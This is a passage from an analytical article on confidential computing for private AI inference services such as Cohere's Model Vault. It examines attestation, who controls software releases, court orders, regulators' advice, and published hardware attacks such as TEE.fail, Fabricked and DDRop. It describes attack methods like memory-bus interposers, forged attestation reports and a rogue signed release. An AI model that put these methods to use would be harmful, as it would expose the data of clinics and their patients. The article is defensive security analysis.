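The chip attests only to the first link, and everything after it depends on Microsoft's layer reporting accurately. Eisoldt and colleagues found in 2025 that this layer was closed to inspection. Cohere counts closed components as part of the hardware vendor's root of trust. That seems fair for AMD's firmware, but the Azure layer comes from the cloud provider. For this version of the product, "not the cloud provider" should therefore read "not the cloud provider, if its own start-up software reports accurately".

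On Intel processors, a service run by Intel checks the evidence. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* calls this verifier independent. It is independent of Cohere, but Intel also made the processor, so the verifier doesn't help a customer who worries about the chip maker. Customers can ask Intel for proof that the service ran unmodified code, but that proof comes from Intel's SGX enclaves. Outdated Intel firmware produces a warning rather than a refusal, so notes can reach a machine that lacks the latest fixes if nobody reads the warning.

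At launch, Cohere only planned to make its serving software open source. It now describes the system image, the container rules and the serving program as open source and reproducible, so a customer can rebuild them and compare the hashes. Each release of the approved list is signed and appears in a public log.

The check happens in the proxy, a small program that runs on the customer's side and sends nothing if the evidence is wrong. The green shield in Cohere's web app is only a status display, and Cohere warns customers not to rely on it. Cohere also hosts a proxy for demonstrations. A clinic using that proxy would presumably be sending its prompts to one of Cohere's computers before they were encrypted for the vault, so it should not test the product with real notes.

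| Service | Open to outsiders | Closed, or promised for later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's Private Processing | Programs, lists of withdrawn versions, identities of authorised machines | Models and system prompts closed |
| Apple's service on its own chips | Published builds and a research environment | |
| Apple's service on Google Cloud | | Programs, research tools, live research servers and an updated guide, all promised in June 2026 |
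| Cohere's Model Vault | System image, container rules, serving program and approved list, according to Cohere | Some firmware from chip makers and cloud platforms closed |

### The power to ship new software

In all three services, someone decides which software the TEE may run. Apple says that it "retains complete control" over the software and that its devices trust only what it has approved. This reassures a user who worries about Google, but not one who worries about Apple, because Apple decides which software to approve.

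Suppose the operator of the clinic's service turns dishonest, or an intruder gets hold of its signing process:

1. The operator builds a version that summarises notes as before but also copies them to another server.
2. It signs this version and enters the hash in the public log.
3. The clinic's software finds a valid signature, a genuine report and a matching log entry, so it connects.
4. The program in the TEE decrypts the notes and copies them out.
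5. A researcher downloads the new version, finds the copying code and raises the alarm.

A public log makes the change detectable but does not prevent it. If the clinic sends 300 notes a day and the researcher needs two weeks to detect the change, the operator will have 4,200 notes by then, even though no part of the confidential computing system failed.

Under Meta's own principles, an attempt to weaken the guarantee must either make the system fail before anyone shares data or become "publicly discoverable". Such a failure protects the messages, but discovery only lets people find out that something happened to them.

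Detection still has considerable value because a company with a reputation to lose will hesitate to publish evidence against itself. The deterrent is weaker for a small operator whose releases nobody reads, and for items that only the company can read, such as Meta's prompts, where the log shows that something changed but not what.

The software that performs the check is another weak spot, because the companies write that too. WhatsApp's app verifies Meta's servers, and Cohere supplies the proxy that verifies Cohere's vault. An update that quietly removed the check would not change any measurement on the server. Customers with their own engineers can inspect a proxy or write another one, but few WhatsApp users could do the same for the app.

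To prevent a bad release from reading its notes, the clinic would need to be able to block the release before it takes effect. It could accept only versions that its own reviewer has approved, or require a second signature from an organisation that the operator doesn't control. Cohere's customers have what they need to review a release, since they can rebuild it and compare the values. But the proxy installs a new list of approved software once it has verified the signature, so the reviewer would have to finish before then. Either arrangement would delay every release, including urgent repairs.

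### When a court asks

Even an honest company may be ordered to hand over customers' prompts. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* addresses this possibility, stating that "there is no plaintext for Cohere to produce". The keys stay in the TEE, and the service keeps nothing afterwards.

If the system works as Cohere describes, it gives past conversations strong protection against legal demands for data. The US CLOUD Act, for example, lets the authorities compel a provider to disclose data on its servers anywhere in the world. A provider that holds only encrypted text has little to disclose, unlike an ordinary AI service with a year of stored chats.

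But an order can still require the companies to hand over what they do hold, such as account details and the times of requests, and it can be directed at the cloud provider instead of the operator. The German authorities' Datenschutzkonferenz resolution adds that a provider may have to give a third party physical access to the hardware, or hand over or replace its keys and certificates. In either case, according to the resolution, the technology does not have the promised effect. A court might also order a company to change its software for the future. Whether a court has that power varies by country and does not depend on the hardware.

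Cohere's *Supported Models* places the encrypted vaults in the United States, with the European Union and Canada to follow. A European clinic that signed up early would therefore have had its notes processed under American jurisdiction. Moving the servers abroad would not necessarily put an American cloud provider beyond the reach of US law, because the CLOUD Act applies to the company wherever its servers are.

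Eisoldt and colleagues suggest that such obligations might be one reason cloud providers keep control of parts of the TCB. They offer no evidence that any provider designed its product with this in mind, and their other explanations seem at least as likely: many customers lack the skill to supply their own firmware, and others want to protect their data from business partners and regard the cloud provider as neutral.

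France's certification scheme for trusted clouds, SecNumCloud, has a section on protection from non-European law. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing alone is not enough to meet that section's requirements, so an American provider could not qualify just by enabling it.

### What the German and French authorities advise

The German authorities wrote their resolution in response to advertising. They object that vendors use "confidential computing" for different things, including plain memory encryption and simple restrictions on who may read certain areas of memory. They add that the underlying techniques came largely from efforts to keep customers on the same hardware apart. The owner of the hardware is a far stronger attacker than another customer, because the owner can manipulate both the machine and its software.

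The Datenschutzkonferenz rejects as untenable the common advertising claim that control over the processing passes entirely to the customer. The provider still controls whether the service runs, and it can delete data unlawfully. The Datenschutzkonferenz also says that absolute confidentiality is impossible and that customers should generally assume a cloud provider has ways to access the data.

That last statement is broader than their argument supports. They accept that the technology can add a great deal of security when nobody physically attacks the hardware, and a provider that would have to open a server is in a very different position from one that can log in and read the data. The statement is still the safer starting assumption for a clinic that handles patient notes, and the seller then has to explain what has changed.

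ANSSI's advice is the strictest. It says that if the clinic considers its cloud provider untrusted or potentially hostile, it should not rely on confidential computing, because there are too many known vulnerabilities to guard against. ANSSI also notes that nobody has evaluated any of the main chip makers' platforms under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, and that no profile for this kind of remote execution exists yet.

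The Datenschutzkonferenz recommends confidential computing as a further layer that typically protects well against other customers on the same hardware and against individual insiders. ANSSI tells cloud customers to enable confidential virtual machines where they can, even without attestation. Doing so makes it harder for another customer to exploit side channels or escape from a virtual machine, and for an administrator to read memory directly.

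Most clinics seem more likely to face an employee who looks up a neighbour's records, or an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password, than a cloud company that conspires against them. For the employee and the intruder, "the provider cannot access your data" is close to true, and the clinic gets that protection with little effort.

The German authorities add that sellers can be more definite once they specify which attacker they mean. The clinic could ask its operator to put something like this in the contract: "While our software processes a note, no administrator at our company or at the cloud provider can read its text through the host. This assumes that the chips and the cloud provider's start-up software work as intended. Both companies can see when you send a request and roughly how long it is. You will receive the source code of every new version 14 days before it handles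 your notes." The operator would probably want an exception for urgent repairs, and the wording does not cover anyone who physically opens the server.

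## Whether the owner of the machine can break in

The people best placed to open a rented server work for the cloud provider, the company the clinic was told it didn't need to trust.

Asad and colleagues describe a tension in AMD's security model. The model assumes that the company housing the machine will not attack the hardware, but it does not assume that the company will run the hypervisor honestly. The same company usually houses the machine and runs the hypervisor, so a company willing to attack through the hypervisor also has physical access to the hardware.

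The chip makers are open about this exclusion. AMD writes in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities".

The trust boundary that Asad and colleagues draw looks odd. They put the memory chips and the wiring that leads to them on the untrusted side, but exclude attacks on that wiring from their threat model. They distrust technicians who can touch a machine only while it is off, but trust anyone with physical access to a running machine. The Consortium's paper counts people with physical access among those a TEE may have to keep out, so a buyer who had read only that paper would expect protection that neither AMD nor Intel promises.

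### Three attacks in a year

Three attacks published between October 2025 and September 2026 show how much this exclusion matters. TEE.fail and DDRop use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module, while Fabricked needs no hardware.

| | TEE.fail | Fabricked | DDRop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | The memory slots, and control of the host's software | Control of the host's software and start-up firmware | One brief visit to the memory slots, and control of the host's software |
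| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | None | $159 in parts |
| Products affected | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the researchers obtained | Intel attestation keys, and a customer's signing keys on AMD | All of a virtual machine's memory, and forged measurements | On TDX, a virtual machine's memory and forged measurements; less on AMD |
| Chip makers' answer | Out of scope, no fix planned | Firmware updates | Out of scope |

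### TEE.fail: keys from repeated patterns

Current server processors encrypt memory in a way that always gives the same result for the same input:

C = E(K, a, m)

The encrypted result depends on the key, the data and the data's address in memory. Nobody can work out the data from the encrypted result alone. But if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result repeats, and anyone watching the wiring can see the repetition. Suppose a clinic's program stores "yes" or "no" at one address to record whether a patient has an allergy. An observer who has learned which encrypted result means "yes" can read every later answer stored there without the key.

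*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to digital signatures. For each signature, a program picks a secret number and uses its digits to look up entries in a small table. The interposer showed which encrypted entries the program fetched, which revealed the number. Knowing the number for a single signature is enough to calculate the signing key.

On Intel's chips, the attackers targeted the component that vouches for attestation keys and took its key from a machine that Intel rated fully up to date. They could then sign a report about any software on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, says the attack takes about 15 minutes and that a forged report containing nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level.

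In the result most relevant to the clinic, Chuang and colleagues combined a forged Intel report with genuine evidence from an NVIDIA graphics processor in a different computer. They then ran a language model's front end without TEE protection, and it passed attestation. They did not have to break NVIDIA's keys, because the forged Intel report falsely linked the graphics processor to a protected virtual machine.

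The researchers obtained less from AMD's chips. AMD's newest processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which stops software from looking for repeated patterns. The interposer can still pick up those patterns because it is on the wiring, and the researchers used them to extract signing keys from a cryptographic library inside a confidential virtual machine. Those keys belonged to the customer's program, not to AMD's attestation system.

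AMD plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position on physical attacks, and that it applies to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 series.

### Fabricked: no screwdriver needed

SEV-SNP is supposed to stop a host that controls only software. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) defeated SEV-SNP without physical access to the machine.

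AMD's server processors consist of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network, Infinity Fabric, that carries memory requests. When the machine starts, firmware that the host controls sets some of the network's routing rules. AMD's security processor should have checked that those rules were locked before it switched on SEV-SNP, but it did not. Its own writes to memory also followed the routing rules for devices before those for memory. A hostile host could therefore divert the writes that set up the Reverse Map Table, leaving the host's own version in memory while the security processor continued as if it had set up the table.

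Schlüter and colleagues used control of the table to switch a running confidential virtual machine into debug mode, which let them read and change all its memory. The customer had checked the attestation report before the switch, so the report's debugging flag did not reveal it. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the virtual machine could not detect a failed one. Over 1,006 trials, the attack took 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds on average.

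They also started an altered system image and replaced its measurement with the genuine image's measurement. The security processor then signed a report containing the false measurement, and the attack worked every time.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products" but also lists fixes for three older series. Zen 5 is the newest generation and the only one the researchers tested. AMD rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10 and records no effect on confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with a demonstration that reads a virtual machine's entire memory.

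AMD released the fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025, and the bulletin lists the minimum firmware version customers should accept for each series. Customers did not learn the reason for the fixes until April 2026, eight months after the researchers had reported the flaw to AMD. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers must hear about a flaw before their customers do because they install the patches, even though this security model treats the providers as possible attackers.

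### DDRop: old data that still decrypts

With Intel's and AMD's memory encryption, the processor can't check whether a value is the latest one written. Suppose the clinic's program changes a record from "no known allergies" to "allergic to penicillin", but the change never reaches the memory chip. The old entry still decrypts correctly, so the program reads it as current.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer, *DDRop*, that drops chosen writes in this way without the processor detecting it. The $159 is the cost of parts per device when building ten, and excludes research and assembly. Earlier interposers for this type of memory could only observe traffic, and required the memory to be slowed down. DDRop runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, after which the attacker works entirely through software.

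Asad and colleagues distinguish between running and idle machines. But technicians normally switch a server off to change its memory modules, so someone allowed to touch only idle machines could install the device and let a colleague use it later.

On Intel's TDX, the researchers dropped the writes that clear a new table of memory addresses, so the table kept entries they had prepared. A virtual machine they controlled could then reach any part of the computer's memory. In TDX's default mode, they used this to put another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its readable memory and restore the original settings. The victim's attestation status did not change. TDX's stronger mode, which has cryptographic integrity checks, blocks that attack. In either mode, however, the researchers could give their own malicious virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one.

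SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack has a more limited effect on SEV-SNP, and that Intel and AMD both say it falls outside their threat models because it requires physical access.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen secret

Stealing the key to one encrypted disk exposes only the clinic's data on that disk, while a stolen attestation key can expose data that the clinic has not sent yet, on machines that the attacker has never touched.

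Suppose someone takes the key from a single Intel server and sets up an ordinary computer with no TEE. The clinic's software connects and sends its nonce. The computer returns a report with that nonce, the expected measurement and a valid signature, so the clinic sends its notes to a machine that doesn't protect them. The same key would work against every other customer that accepts a report from any genuine Intel chip. It would also get a key service to release the weights of a confidential model.

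The attacker still has to get the clinic to connect to the wrong computer, for example through a diversion attack. A dishonest service operator can skip this step, because the clinic already connects to whatever machine the operator chooses.

Forging a measurement on one machine, as in Fabricked and DDRop, is less dangerous than stealing a key, which can be copied to any number of computers. The false report comes from the compromised machine, so the attacker has to keep that machine running and repeat the attack elsewhere.

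The key cannot decrypt notes that the clinic sent in the past. It also identifies the chip it came from, so a customer who knows which chip to reject can do so. Some ordinary secrets can do just as much damage if stolen. Chuang and colleagues extracted one node's key from Secret, a blockchain system that runs private contracts in SGX. Without forging any attestation, they used it to obtain the master key that all the nodes shared, which gave them access to the contents of the whole network.

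### What an update can repair

Fabricked depended on a missing check that AMD could add in firmware. Most other attacks by hostile host software could also be fixed with updates. One of them, StackWarp, let a host run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine (The Hacker News, *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs*, 2026). AMD had already released updates for most of the affected processors when the attack became public in January. In May, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) disclosed another attack through Infinity Fabric in *BreakFAST*, and AMD accepted the attack as within scope.

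Fixing one flaw has not secured the design. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) showed that a host could again corrupt the routing, this time by sending the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controlled. Much as with Fabricked, the attacker could then read memory and forge reports.

This list doesn't show that Intel's chips are safer. Schlüter and colleagues chose AMD because it publishes enough documentation and source code to study, whereas Intel's equivalent checks are proprietary and undocumented. They cite a review in which Google's security researchers considered malicious start-up firmware on TDX and found no weakness, but those researchers also complained about missing specifications.

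Some software attacks leave damage that no update can undo. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret seed from first-generation SEV-SNP chips, the EPYC 7003 series. With the seed, an attacker can sign as any firmware version, and so can make a compromised chip appear to have the Fabricked fix even if it doesn't.

AMD replied that its expert saw no need for action, because the attack begins with a flaw the company had already disclosed. That reply overlooks the purpose of giving each firmware version its own signing key, which was to limit the damage from old flaws. A clinic that considers a hostile host a real threat should avoid that series, because the clinic can't tell a compromised chip's reports from genuine ones.

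TEE.fail and DDRop exploit design choices in the memory encryption. To stop patterns from repeating, the processor has to mix in something that changes with every write, such as a counter. To detect old data, it also has to store each block's latest counter where an attacker can't alter it. If each 64-byte block had an 8-byte counter, a server with 1 terabyte of protected memory would need 128 gigabytes of counters. That is far too much to fit inside the processor, so the counters would have to go into ordinary memory, where an attacker could replay them too. To detect that, the processor would need a tree of hashes like dm-verity's and would have to update it on every write.

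Intel's older SGX for personal computers had stronger protection of this kind, but for only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped it to support 1 terabyte on servers. TDX's stronger mode adds a check value to each block, which detects altered data but not an old block put back with its old check value. Chuang and colleagues also report that Intel says no microcode update can change the encryption engine, so these weaknesses will last at least until new hardware replaces today's servers.

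A chip maker may still fix a flaw it calls "out of scope", because the term describes only what the company promises to protect against. After an earlier physical attack, AMD changed its firmware to check for a different memory trick when the machine starts. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) also reports a fix for a flaw that requires physical access, though the company maintains that its threat model did not oblige it to provide one.

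### Cost, scale and reputation

Physical attacks no longer require the expensive laboratories that defenders of the technology used to cite. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment and built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. DDRop's parts cost less than a sixth of that, and its designs are public. Developing such an attack still takes rare skill, but repeating a published one takes much less.

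A better reply is that someone has to visit every machine. Fitting DDRop devices to all of a cloud provider's 10,000 servers would cost about $1.6 million in parts and require 10,000 installations, which employees would surely notice. The need for physical access protects the clinic from a technician who can reach one rack and doesn't know where the clinic's virtual machine will run next. It protects the clinic much less from the provider, which decides where each virtual machine runs and could modify one server and move the clinic's work there.

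The need for two kinds of access is a more useful obstacle. TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the host's software and physical access to its hardware. If a provider assigns these to different employees, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, though the company as a whole still has both kinds of access.

Reputation is also a deterrent. A large cloud provider that bugged its own servers would risk its whole business to read one clinic's notes. But the deterrent depends on the chance of getting caught, and the victims of Fabricked and DDRop see nothing unusual. It also does little to deter the likely attackers De Meulemeester and colleagues list: insiders with access to the racks, people who tamper with equipment in transit, and authorities that legally compel access. Fear of scandal would discourage a provider from reading unencrypted memory just as well. It is a reason to trust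 the provider, and confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

### Tying a machine to a known building

After TEE.fail, several services began to check a machine's location or owner in addition to the software it runs. These checks use the chip identifier, and even a report forged with a stolen key contains the identifier of the chip the key came from.

*TEE Anchor* lets an organisation sign a certificate for each of its chips. The customer's software checks the attestation report as usual, then confirms that the chip in the report has a certificate from the expected organisation. On TDX and SGX, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can withdraw its certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

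Intel has a similar scheme for its processors, and AMD offers cloud companies a signing key that shows which company a report came from. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, goes further by keeping a shared, signed register that links chips to physical locations. Its members may inspect a machine in person or attach a tamper-evident radio tag, and a majority must approve each entry. Apple's public ledger of the Google hardware in Private Cloud Compute serves a related purpose.

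These measures work against outsiders. An attacker who buys a server, breaks into it at home and passes off its reports as coming from a reputable cloud would fail the check, because the chip is not on the list. Such attackers are a serious problem for blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own machine, as many of the systems in *TEE.fail* do.

They help much less against the owner of the building. *TEE Anchor* does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and it says its guarantee relies on "trust in the organization's physical security". For the clinic, this reasoning becomes circular. The clinic does not need to trust the cloud provider because the hardware keeps the provider out, and the hardware is safe because it is in the provider's data centre.

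Inspection by outside witnesses is better evidence than the provider's word, but a visit in March can't rule out an interposer installed in June. Apple's ledger has the same limit, because it records which machines belong to the service, and a listed machine keeps its identity after someone opens it. Apple is at least a separate company with its own reasons to supervise Google, whereas ordinary cloud customers rarely have such a supervisor.

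### Who is stopped, slowed or not stopped

| Attacker | Outcome for the clinic | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another customer on the same machine | Stopped by the basic isolation, apart from side channels | The hardware keeps other virtual machines out |
| An employee who copies memory with ordinary tools | Stopped | The copy is encrypted |
| An intruder or administrator with full control of the host's software | Slowed | Needs a flaw that is still open, and researchers keep finding them |
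| An outsider with a stolen attestation key | Stopped if the clinic accepts only listed chips and the stolen key's chip is not one of them; otherwise not stopped | The forged report is valid |
| A technician with a few minutes at the server | Slowed | Also needs control of the host's software |
| The cloud provider acting as a company, or an authority that can compel it | Not stopped | Has the hardware, the software and the choice of machine |

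The table describes a clinic that checks attestation properly and refuses outdated firmware. Without those checks, an intruder could use a flaw that AMD fixed a year ago.

ANSSI's advice to change providers or use one's own hardware fits the evidence for a clinic that fears the attacker in the last row. Changing providers helps only if the clinic trusts the new one more. The clinic could also split two roles that one company usually combines, by placing its servers with a data centre company that has no login to them and hiring another company, with no access to the building, to run the host's software. An attack like DDRop would then require both companies to cooperate, or one to break into the other's part.
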